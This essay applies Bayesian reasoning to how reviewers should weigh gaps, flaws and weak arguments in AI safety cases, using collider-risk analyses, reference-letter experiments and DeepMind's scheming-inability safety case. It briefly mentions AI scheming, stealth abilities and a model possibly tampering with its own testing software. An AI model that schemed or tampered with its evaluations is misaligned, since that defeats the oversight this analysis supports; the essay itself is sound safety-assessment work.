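A reviewer's estimate of danger can also rise because an argument that seemed strong turns out to be flawed. The clearest account of this comes from the study of catastrophes with very low probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance given that the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for an unsound one, the full probability is

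P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their illustration, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the figure in the report. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic error rate. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

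Their real examples are particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on evidence that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. The analysis took around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

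In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a subtler flaw in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider had already been running for five years on the flawed analysis. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, much lower than the original estimate. Discovering the flaw had removed some of the grounds for thinking that the collider was safe, but it hadn't shown that the collider was dangerous.

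At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, the main worry was that collisions might create a black hole. Physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each of which matters only if those before it fail:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once.
- If it did not decay, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that got trapped in planets and stars, with visible results.
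- If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far larger.

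Ord and colleagues calculate how low the LHC's risk would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious error, the probability of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

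They also admit that nobody has much idea of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and this is the weakest point in their calculation. At the earlier collider, repairing a real flaw led to a lower estimate of risk, which suggests that 0.15% may not be so bold. But that is one example, and a flaw in the basic physics might have turned out differently.

In a safety case, P(X | ¬A) serves as the baseline, the risk that remains once the reviewer stops relying on the argument. However, X here is the catastrophe itself, whereas baseline risk is the probability that the system's risk exceeds a bound. If the reviewer in the first worked example finds a strong argument, lowers the estimate from 30% to 7%, and then discovers a fatal flaw, the estimate goes back to 30% because the flawed argument gave no reason to lower it. The same happens when an undercutting defeater cancels a good test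 result.

Whether the estimate should rise above 30% depends on whether a safe system would have come with a sound argument. If experts overlooked the flaw for five years, developers with safe systems would probably have made the same mistake, and the estimate should stay near 30%. If 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones would have had a sound argument instead, the flawed argument should be treated as a missing one, and the estimate rises to 49%. More than half of the increase from 7% to 49% comes from withdrawing reassurance that the flawed argument never justified.

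Ord and colleagues' proposed correction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer claims a one in ten million risk of catastrophe, and a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. These invented figures give an overall risk of about one in 100,000, or 100 times the claim. If the developer had claimed a risk of 0.1%, the same doubts would not have changed the estimate.

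One objection to their method is that a possible flaw in an argument makes the risk more uncertain, but not necessarily higher. They accept this for arguments in general, but when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that a disaster is nearly certain lowers the estimate.

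### When "uncertain" is the right answer

Kuramitsu (2015) makes a broader form of that objection in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, writing that a lack of evidence means it is uncertain whether a system is dependable and does not directly mean that it isn't. Kuramitsu was describing ASPEN, a website where university students wrote and submitted programming exercises. The people responsible for it wrote an assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case but can cover other properties, such as whether a service stays available. The developer supported most claims with other people's experience reports from the internet and left some without evidence.

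The best argument against treating a gap in a safety case as evidence of danger is that developers leave gaps for reasons that apply to safe and dangerous systems alike. They run out of time or money, or no regulator has asked for more. To raise the probability of danger because of a gap, a reviewer would need to know what percentage of dangerous systems have such gaps and what percentage of safe ones do, and nobody has measured either. On this view, it would be more honest to write "unknown" and leave the estimate unchanged.

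Much of this is correct. If the reasons for a gap are unrelated to the state of the system, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not move. ASPEN's developer, who had no regulator to satisfy and relied mainly on borrowed evidence, may well have left the same gaps in the case for a better or a worse system. The point about unmeasured percentages is less convincing, because a reviewer who leaves the estimate unchanged is also making an assumption, that the two percentages are equal.

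An untested claim also has to be treated as unknown. ASPEN's assurance case claimed that its servers could add capacity as traffic grew. The operator had never tested this with real traffic, and nobody objected. Then the service went down in the middle of a class. The team first suspected software bugs, and the operator took three weeks to discover that traffic from about 40 students in one room had grown faster than the servers could add capacity. The assurance case had assumed 100 students working from home, with no more than five connected at once.

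The missing test was probably not much evidence that the servers would fail. Nothing in Kuramitsu's account suggests that the operator ran the test and hid a bad result, or would have been more likely to run it on better servers. The team mistakenly treated an unsupported claim as a supported one, when they should have kept to the baseline estimate for untested servers. One failure also can't show how often untested claims are false, because nobody notices the ones that turn out to be true.

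Kuramitsu's view fails when the state of the system affects what the developer can write. A developer may run a test, get a bad result and leave it out, or avoid the test because the result would probably be bad. Even if the developer is completely open, some arguments are easier to make for a safe system because its tests come out well. In all three situations, the argument is missing more often when the system is unsafe. How much more often depends partly on the developer's competence.

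Treating a missing result as mere uncertainty is most clearly wrong when the test is inexpensive and routine and most developers supply the result on request. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones would have a good result to report. A missing result is then 10 times as likely if the system is unsafe, which raises the estimated probability of danger from 30% to 81%. A reviewer who calls the gap "uncertainty" and stays at 30% has ignored strong evidence.

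Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, questions whether probabilities capture everything scientists do with missing evidence. Researchers who study the Earth's distant past rarely expect to find any particular trace, yet they still argue from its absence. Brewer defends this practice because it helps them investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. A missing argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.04 can be useful to a reviewer in the same way. It may prompt the reviewer to ask why the argument is missing and whether anyone has tried to make it, though the estimate of danger should barely change until the reviewer has answers.

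## Allowing for the developer's competence

A missing argument is more worrying when the developer could easily have supplied it. A capable team with a safe system would usually have written the argument, so its absence suggests that something about the system prevented it. A team that struggles to write any safety argument would probably have omitted this one whatever system it had built.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives a simple model of how much to believe a source that may be unreliable. The model has three variables: whether a claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports, which depends on the other two. A reviewer can apply the model to a safety case by making the variables whether the system is safe, whether the developer is competent, and whether the safety case has a strong argument or a gap. "Competent" here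 means able to produce a strong argument if the system is safe. The competence prior is the probability the reviewer gives to the developer being competent before reading the safety case.

### The same gap from different developers

In this model, a strong argument is likely only if the developer is competent and the system is safe. With invented figures, the probability of a gap is:

- 0.2 if the system is safe and the developer is competent
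- 0.9 if the system is safe and the developer is not competent
- 0.9 if the system is unsafe and the developer is competent
- 0.95 if the system is unsafe and the developer is not competent

The 0.2 allows for competent developers who run out of time or prefer not to disclose the material. The last two figures are below 1 because an unsafe system occasionally comes with a strong argument that contains a mistake nobody has noticed.

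The reviewer rarely knows whether the developer is competent, and so has to average over both possibilities. If *c* is the competence prior, then

P(gap | safe) = 0.2*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)

P(gap | unsafe) = 0.9*c* + 0.95(1 − *c*)

Assume for now that competent and incompetent developers are equally likely to have safe systems, and that the baseline risk is 30% for both. The results for three competence priors are:

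| Competence prior | Gap if safe | Gap if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Risk after a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 90.5% | 3.35 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 92.5% | 1.68 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 94.5% | 1.14 | 33% |

The same gap in a safety case nearly doubles the estimate of danger when the developer is probably competent, but barely changes it when the developer probably isn't. Unsafe systems nearly always have the gap, whoever made them, so almost all of the difference comes from the false-alarm rate (how often safe systems have the gap), which rises from 27% to 83% as confidence in the developer falls.

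Doubt about the developer's competence also limits how much any gap can count as evidence of risk. Even if competent developers with safe systems always supplied the argument, and no unsafe system ever had it, a competence prior of 0.5 would leave a false-alarm rate of 45%. The likelihood ratio could then be no higher than 2.2, and the risk after a gap no higher than 49%. With a competence prior of 0.1, the risk could be no higher than 35%. Hahn and colleagues find the same kind of limit in their model: evidence from a partly reliable source can change a reader's belief only so far, however strong it is.

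They also tested whether people reason this way, using 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one scenario, somebody argues that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The number of experiments was one or fifty, and the source was the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students rated the argument as stronger when it rested on more experiments and when it came from the better source. The number of experiments also made more difference when the source was good, as the model predicts, but this interaction was far smaller than the effect of either factor alone. People seem to adjust in the right direction, but a reviewer who relies on intuition may allow too little for the developer's competence.

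In the first row of the table, the risk after a reviewer finds a gap is 59%. If the reviewer then learns that the developer is definitely not competent, the estimate falls to 31%, because incompetence is a good enough explanation of the gap. If the reviewer instead learns that the developer is definitely competent, the estimate rises to 66%. Psychologists call the first change "explaining away". In Judea Pearl's standard example, which *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes, someone who hears that their burglar alarm has gone off suspects a burglary, but less so once the radio reports an earthquake that could have set it off.

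*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on how people reason about causes, gives the condition for one possible cause to explain away another. If the two are independent, the first explains away the second when the likelihood ratio for the second is smaller with the first present. In the competence model, the likelihood ratio for a gap is 4.5 if the developer is competent and 1.06 if not, so the condition holds.

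### When competence also makes systems safer

Hahn and colleagues use a model in which the truth of a claim is independent of the reliability of its source. This makes sense for a magazine reporting on a drug, because the drug's side effects don't depend on who reports them. But an AI developer has built the system its safety case describes, and a team that understands the risks well enough to argue about them may also be better at reducing them.

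Suppose that 80% of competent developers' systems are safe, but only 40% of other developers' systems. The baseline risk now depends on the competence prior. With a prior of 0.9, a reviewer can expect the following among 1,000 systems:

| | Systems | Systems with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, competent developer | 720 | 144 |
| Unsafe, competent developer | 180 | 162 |
| Safe, developer not competent | 40 | 36 |
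| Unsafe, developer not competent | 60 | 57 |
| Total | 1,000 | 399 |

Of the 399 systems with the gap, 219 are unsafe, so the risk rises from 24% to 55%. The same calculation for all three priors gives:

| Competence prior | Baseline risk | Likelihood ratio | Risk after a gap | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24% | 3.85 | 55% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.16 | 59% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 1.23 | 61% | 5 |

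The reviewer's earlier opinion of the developer's competence now mostly affects how much the gap changes their confidence in the system, rather than how confident they end up. A reviewer who trusted the developer can lose a lot of confidence, while one who distrusted it was already worried and roughly expected the gap.

Whether competence and safety are independent affects how much reviewers disagree. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that the same evidence can make people's beliefs diverge if they start with different views of how reliable its source is. Something similar happens when competence and safety are independent. Two reviewers who agree on a baseline risk of 30%, but have competence priors of 0.9 and 0.1, end up 26 percentage points apart after reading the same safety case. When competence makes systems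 safer, reviewers with those competence priors start 32 points apart and end six points apart.

The close agreement in the second case depends on the invented figures. A gap multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5 for a competent developer and by 1.06 for an incompetent one, so the two end at the same risk if the incompetent developer's baseline odds are about 4.3 times as high. In the example they are six times as high (6:4 compared with 1:4), which is slightly more than enough to cancel the difference. If competence had a smaller effect on safety, so that the ratio fell below 4.3, a gap would leave the competent developer looking more dangerous.

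Explaining away can also reverse. If the reviewer in the first row finds the gap and then learns that the developer is not competent, the estimated risk rises from 55% to 61%. Incompetence still explains the missing argument, but it also makes a worse system more likely. Whether it should reassure a reviewer therefore depends on whether the developer is bad only at writing safety cases or also at building safe systems.

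### How a gap changes belief in the developer

A gap should also lower the reviewer's estimate of the developer's competence. In the example of 1,000 systems, 306 of the 399 gaps come from competent developers, so finding a gap lowers the probability that the developer is competent from 0.9 to 0.77. A strong argument would raise it to 0.99. If competence and safety are independent, a gap lowers it to 0.80 instead.

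An unlikely message casts doubt on its source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. If it comes from a family member, the recipient may worry about what has happened to that person. If it comes from an acquaintance, it looks like a scam, because a real acquaintance would be much less likely to send it. A gap in a safety case is similarly unlikely from a developer the reviewer thought competent, so it casts doubt on the developer.

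In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise their opinion of a source in this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of various sources from 0 to 10, then rated them again after hearing what each source had said. One source, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended either plenty of drinks or valium for a severe cough. Surprising claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected ones raised them by about 0.45. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, the rise was similar, but the fall was only 0.2 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So people don't reliably downgrade a source when they should, and a reviewer who admires a developer may still admire it after finding a gap.

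Some participants made what would be a different error here. They became less inclined to believe a claim when an unreliable source made it, as if the source were more likely to be wrong than right. That can be reasonable if the source is a habitual liar, but an incompetent developer is not a liar, and its systems don't become more dangerous when it writes a good argument. In the model, such a developer produces a strong argument for 10% of its safe systems and 5% of its unsafe ones, so a strong argument from it is still evidence of safety, though weak.

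After a gap, the reviewer's beliefs about the system and the developer are no longer independent. In the version where they start out independent, with a competence prior of 0.9, the probability that the developer is competent after the gap is 0.67 if the system is safe and 0.90 if it is unsafe. If the system is safe, the missing argument suggests that the developer struggled to write one, whereas an unsafe system explains the gap even if the developer is competent. If there are other gaps, the reviewer has to keep track of each combination of safety and competence, since several gaps may have the same cause.

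### Building skill and arguing skill

So far, one variable has covered both building skill, the ability to make a system safe, and arguing skill, the ability to show that it is safe. The two probably go together to some extent, because testing a system thoroughly helps with both. But developers can easily have one without the other. A careful engineering team may have nobody who has written a safety case, while a careless company can hire experienced safety case writers.

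The two skills belong in different parts of the calculation. Building skill affects the baseline risk, and arguing skill affects the likelihood ratio of a gap. The competence prior, as defined here, is about arguing skill. Keeping the figures from the previous example but separating the skills gives four kinds of developer:

| Building skill | Arguing skill | Baseline risk | Risk after a gap | Risk after a strong argument |
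|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Good | Poor | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Poor | Good | 60% | 87% | 16% |
| Poor | Poor | 60% | 61% | 43% |

A single measure of competence gets the middle two rows wrong. If a good builder argues badly, a gap is close to meaningless, and a reviewer who treated it as a serious warning would be punishing poor writing. A gap is extremely worrying when it comes from a poor builder who argues well, because that developer had a high chance of building something dangerous and could have defended the system if it were safe.

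Arguing skill must also mean skill at producing *sound* arguments. A gifted advocate may be able to write an impressive argument for the safety of any system. If a poor builder could supply a convincing argument for 80% of its safe systems and 70% of its unsafe ones, such an argument would lower the estimated risk from 60% only to 57%, rather than to 16% as in the table. A gap would also be weaker evidence, raising the estimate only to 69%. A reviewer who is impressed by a developer's past safety cases therefore needs to know whether anyone has checked them.

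DeepMind's scheming case suggests that a developer's skill at arguing can vary even within one document. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls the case's tests thoughtful, but reports that little more than a short paragraph supports the premise about human oversight. DeepMind's competence at designing tests would be a poor guide to whether it would argue well about workplace oversight. Skill at arguing safety cases is scarce outside the company too. For some of the six reviewers, all with strong technical backgrounds, this was their first work on safety cases. A prior on competence should therefore be specific to a kind of argument, because a single figure for the whole company is likely to mislead.

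DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe because it lacks certain abilities, but the same review points out that situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, also make an AI product more useful. The developer is therefore working to create some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. A team that is better at building capable models could be more likely to build one that breaks this sort of safety case. When a safety case rests on what a model can't do, the reviewer shouldn't assume that a more skilled developer means a lower baseline risk. That assumption is more reasonable when safety depends on protections, such as monitoring, that a skilled team would build better.

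### When the reviewer can check the argument

A developer's competence matters less when there is an argument to read. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. On that alone, most people would believe the geologist. But if both present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist has little advantage. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and it adds little for someone who has already examined them.

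Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the path is slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change this. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In symbols,

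P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In the competence model, with a baseline risk of 30%, an argument that looks strong lowers the risk to 5% if the developer is competent and to 18% if it isn't. Suppose the reviewer then checks the argument with a method that exposes nine out of ten mistaken arguments for unsafe systems and passes every argument for a safe one. If the argument passes, the risk is about 0.5% for the competent developer and 2% for the other. The check therefore reduces the difference made by the developer's competence from more than 12 percentage points to less than two.

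Yudkowsky gives several reasons why authority never becomes completely irrelevant. A reader who can't follow the argument hears only "impressive noises". Experts are more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. And some steps depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. In a comment on the essay, Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences who can understand them, and that the arguments people do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually give authority too much weight when they can partly assess the arguments themselves. Another commenter argued in 2024 that the opposite error had become common, because many people overestimate their ability to judge technical arguments and so trust persuasive cranks over experts.

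Hanson's objection applies to AI safety cases. Reviewers may see test scores but not the tests, or the conclusion of a threat analysis but not the analysis. They can check some steps, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For steps they can't check, such as whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, they still depend on the developer's competence. To deal with this, a reviewer can mark each step of the argument as verified or taken on trust.

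People find it hard to ignore authority even when they should. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* reviews an experiment by Rehder in which one thing caused a second, which caused a third. Even when Rehder told people the state of the second, their judgement of the third still depended on the first, which could no longer make any difference. A reviewer may similarly keep giving a famous laboratory extra credit after checking every step of its argument. In another study, however, which used a simpler task and plenty of data, about two-thirds of participants consistently got the causal structure right.

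A reviewer can't screen off the developer's competence when an argument is missing, because there is nothing to check. In the model where competence and safety are independent, the reviewer learns nothing about the system from the developer's competence before the safety case arrives. Once the reviewer finds a gap, competence makes a difference of 35 percentage points, from 31% for an incompetent developer to 66% for a competent one. A reviewer with limited time to investigate the developer should therefore spend it on the arguments that are missing or can't be checked.

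### Evidence for the competence prior

The best evidence of a developer's skill at making safety arguments is what it produced for earlier systems that were safe. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 0.5 probability that the developer is competent, and that competent developers produce a strong argument for a safe system 80% of the time and incompetent ones 10% of the time. If the developer produced a strong argument of the same kind for an earlier safe system, the probability should rise to about 0.89. If it left a gap, the probability should fall to about 0.18. One past case can therefore be strong evidence, as long as the same people are still doing the work and the new argument is no harder than the old one. The most worrying pattern is a developer that supplied an argument for its last few models and leaves it out for the next.

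This method works only if the reviewer knows that the earlier system was safe, which is often hard to establish. The earlier safety case might have had a gap because the system was dangerous, even if it never caused an accident. Errors that came to light later are easier to use, especially if the reviewer knows who found them. A developer that finds and publishes a mistake in its own safety case has shown that it can check its work, whereas a mistake that outsiders find after release is one the developer failed to catch.

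The reviewer should avoid judging a developer's competence by whether its conclusions agree with their own. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) distinguish between revising trust in a source once the outcome is known and revising it based on how well the source's statements fit one's existing beliefs. They describe recent results for a leading model of belief-based revision as "disastrous", although their own simulations were somewhat more encouraging. A reviewer who is convinced that a system is dangerous could take any argument for its safety as a sign that the developer is incompetent, and then dismiss the argument for that reason.

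If the track record is short, the reviewer can look at how the developer works. The third counter-case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is a useful guide to what to ask about:

- whether the developer controls changes to a model and repeats its tests after each update
- whether anyone independent has checked the testing software, which a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with
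- whether somebody has the authority to stop a release for safety reasons
- whether safety staff have proven qualifications, can report problems without blame, and learn from past incidents

Most of these are evidence of skill at building systems as well as at arguing for their safety, so a good answer may both lower the baseline risk and make any gap more significant. They are also only indirect evidence, because a company can have an impressive process on paper and still write poor arguments. Other safety-critical industries require proof of competence for safety roles, but the reviewers found no comparable scheme for people who evaluate AI. Until there is one, a reviewer will often have to try a range of priors, such as 0.5 to 0.9, and see whether the conclusion changes.

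The reviewer should not use the gap itself as evidence when setting the prior for the developer's competence. The calculation already allows for the possibility that the developer is incompetent, so lowering the prior because of the gap, and then assessing the same gap with the lower prior, counts the gap twice. In the independent version, a reviewer who starts with a prior of 0.9 should reach a risk of 59%, but one who first drops to 0.80 because of the gap gets 53%. The mistake makes the system look safer because it attributes too much of the gap to incompetence.

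It is easy to count a weakness twice by accident. The same counter-case points out that DeepMind said to take the human scores it used for comparison "with a pinch of salt" and called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers thought a proper process for ensuring competence would have caught these weaknesses. A reader assessing an argument about a different subject might reasonably mark DeepMind down for them. But someone assessing the tests that use those scores and thresholds has to count the weaknesses either in advance, as evidence about the developer's competence, or as part of the gap, not both.

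A reviewer can prevent most of this by writing down the competence prior before opening the safety case, or by writing down the model. *BARD* (2020) describes a method for groups of analysts to build probability models together. It notes that people have trouble with both explaining away and screening off, and that an explicit diagram of causes with probabilities attached handles both correctly. The competence model needs only four gap probabilities, a competence prior and a baseline risk for each kind of developer. The reviewer may not be very confident in any of these figures, but the arithmetic will apply them consistently.

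### Does a low prior excuse careless developers?

A company could conclude from the first table that it would benefit from looking incompetent. Two developers start with a baseline risk of 30% and leave the same gap, but the risk rises to 59% for the one with a good reputation and to 33% for the one with a bad reputation.

The less competent developer's advantage is smaller than it seems, because the missing or weak argument still raises its risk estimate, and the developer has little prospect of bringing the estimate down. With a competence prior of 0.1, the chance of a strong argument is about 14%, and even a strong argument would lower the risk only to 12%, which isn't enough if the developer needs to get below 10%. With a prior of 0.9, the chance is 54%, and a strong argument would lower the risk to 5%.

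A developer that neglects its safety case may also neglect the system. In the second version of the model, a gap raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 56% to 61% for the developer with a 0.1 prior of being competent, and from 24% to 55% for the one with a 0.9 prior. The bad reputation therefore raises the final probability slightly more than the smaller likelihood ratio lowers it. But this holds only if competence affects safety enough. If 60% of incompetent developers' systems were safe instead of 40%, a gap would leave a developer known to be incompetent at 41% and a competent one at 53%. The objection is therefore right when poor developers build systems nearly as safe as everyone else's. The reviewer should then be less alarmed by their gaps, even if that seems unfair to developers who usually do better.

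A careless developer that could have written the argument but didn't bother is still competent in the sense used here. If it is equally careless about safe and unsafe systems, a reviewer can still learn little about any particular system from the gaps in its safety case, but needs to find out whether the developer is careless about more than the paperwork. A developer might also pretend to be incompetent to hide a bad result, though this is harder for a company that has written good safety cases for its earlier models.

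The rest of the objection is about incentives rather than evidence. A regulator may want to punish carelessness so that developers take more care next time. It can do so by refusing permission to every developer who leaves the gap, including the one whose risk estimate rose only from 30% to 33%, without exaggerating how much more dangerous the gap made the system look.

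## When a weak argument counts against its own conclusion

Developers sometimes fill a gap in a safety case with an argument that supports the claim a little but falls well short of proving it. Taken alone, such an argument should make a reviewer slightly less worried. But it can leave the reviewer more worried than before reading the safety case, because the reviewer expected the developer's best argument, and a weak one suggests that the developer has nothing better.

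### Faint praise

Suppose a maths teacher writes a reference for James, who wants to study maths at university, and mentions only that he is polite and punctual. These are good qualities, but most readers will think less of James as a mathematician. The teacher knows how good he is at maths and presumably wants him to get the place, so would have praised his maths if it deserved praise. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) argue that readers think less of James because this praise is missing, and call the inference an implicit argument from ignorance.

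Bayes' rule seems to forbid such a drop, since evidence that is more probable when a claim is true can't make the claim less believable. An earlier version of the work, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gets round this by allowing the teacher three options: to write that James is good at maths, to write that he isn't, or to leave the subject out. If *h* is the claim that James is good at maths and *n* is the teacher leaving it out, then

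P(h | n) = P(h) × P(n | h) / P(n)

The omission (*n*) lowers belief that James is good at maths (*h*) whenever P(n | h) is smaller than P(n | not h). Whether it is smaller depends on what the writer knows and wants. A tutor who barely knows James would leave out his maths whether he was good or bad at it, so the omission is almost no evidence either way. If the writer prefers to report faults, the omission is slight evidence that he is good at maths. The inference also assumes that the writer is honest, because a dishonest one would praise James's maths even if he were bad at it.

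It also matters how complete the reader can expect the account to be. Harris and colleagues give the example of a railway timetable. It lists every stop, so a passenger who doesn't find Oxford on it can be confident that the train won't stop there.

The formula covers only the omission, but the remark about punctuality is also some evidence in itself. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2017) makes a similar distinction in a model of court cases, between what a jury learns from the face value of a piece of evidence and what it learns from a party's choice to disclose it. A weak argument lowers belief in its conclusion only if what is missing counts against the conclusion more than the argument's face value supports it.

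### Testing the effect with a reference letter

Harris and colleagues gave 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University an application from a fictional student, James, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a university should accept him to study maths. The students then read a reference and rated him again. For one group, James's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and did his best to look smart. A second group read the same remark from a tutor who met James once a term. For the third group, the maths teacher first praised James's sharp and critical mind, then made the same remark.

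The remark lowered the ratings when it was all the maths teacher wrote. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, and it *raised* the ratings when it followed the praise. The average changes were all under eight points. One student explained a lower rating by saying that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability".

The students also rated how likely the teacher or tutor would be to leave out James's maths if he was good at it, and if he wasn't. Of the 62 students who had read only the weak remark and answered these questions, 58 thought the omission more likely if James was bad at maths. The theory predicts that the other four would not lower their ratings, and none did, but four people are too few to show much. At least 26 students in the tutor's group gave answers that imply some drop, yet that group showed no reliable drop. Predicted and actual ratings also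 correlated only moderately, at 0.43. The firmest result is the contrast between the remark on its own and the same remark after praise.

### One test in two roles

The same thing can happen with a test of an AI model. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a company's computer network. The best support would be a realistic test in which specialists try to get the best performance out of the model, and it has good tools and several days to attack a copy of a real network. Instead, the developer gave the model 20 short hacking puzzles, and it failed most of them.

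In this example, the figures are invented and the baseline risk is 30%. The probability that a model fails most of the puzzles is 0.9 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe. The probability that the safety case includes a realistic test with a reassuring result is 0.6 if the model is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe. For simplicity, we treat the puzzle results and the realistic test as independent given whether the model is safe.

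| What the reviewer takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzles alone, at face value | 0.67 | 22% |
| The puzzles as main support, with no realistic test | 1.5 | 39% |
| A realistic test | 0.17 | 7% |
| A realistic test, with the puzzles as a supplement | 0.11 | 5% |

The puzzles multiply the odds of danger by two-thirds in every row where they appear. But when they are the main support, the reviewer also learns that there is no realistic test, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. Together, these raise the estimate from 30% to 39%, even though the puzzles themselves are evidence of safety. When the puzzles follow a realistic test, they lower the estimate from 7% to 5%.

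With these figures, the puzzles count against safety only if more than 40% of safe models would have come with a realistic test. The share might be only 20% if the developer lacks the competence to run such a test, which would put it in the same position as James's tutor. The estimate then falls to 24%.

Deleting the puzzles wouldn't help the developer, because the missing realistic test would then raise the estimate to 49%. But a weak argument can be worse than a missing one if the missing one might just be unfinished. A university that hasn't yet received James's reference learns little about his maths. If the letter then arrives and praises only his punctuality, the university learns that his teacher had the chance to write something better and didn't. Similarly, a developer that calls the puzzles its main evidence gives the reviewer reason to believe that nothing stronger is coming.

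### How strong the best argument should be

McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied how people react to two sides of a dispute. In four experiments, they found that a case people judged to be weakly favourable to one side often increased confidence in the other side. They proposed that people compare a case with a *minimum acceptable strength*, and treat anything below it as evidence against the side that presented it. A simple version of the idea is

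new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the case − minimum acceptable strength)

According to Harris and colleagues' summary of the experiments, people set this minimum above neutral because they expect each side to select evidence in its own favour, and they set it higher for the second side if the first has made a strong case. Harris and colleagues think Bayes' rule can explain their own results without a separate minimum.

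The Stick Contest, a game described in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), helps to show where the minimum should be. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge, who can't see the sticks, has to decide whether their average length is above or below five inches. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", and the other if the judge decides "shorter". Each contestant may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

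Suppose that every length is equally likely and that the "longer" contestant shows a six-inch stick. If the contestant chose it at random, the chance that the average is above five inches is about 58%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four must be shorter than six inches, and the chance falls to about 4%. The minimum acceptable strength, meaning the length a stick must exceed to support "longer", is therefore about 7.7 inches for a contestant who always shows the best evidence, compared with five inches for one who chooses at random. Both thresholds follow from Bayes' rule, which supports Harris and colleagues' view.

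Barnett and colleagues had 723 people play the judge. Beforehand, they asked each person which stick from an example set a contestant would show first. About two-thirds expected the strongest. Weak evidence backfired only among these people. After seeing a stick just one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, they rated their belief in the contestant's claim at 34.7 on average, on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral. The average among the others was 50.1.

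A belief of 34.7 is still far above the 4% that follows if the contestant always shows the longest stick. Either these participants expected contestants to hold back their best stick fairly often, or they underreacted to the weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues mention that a contestant may hold back the strongest evidence to appear more neutral.

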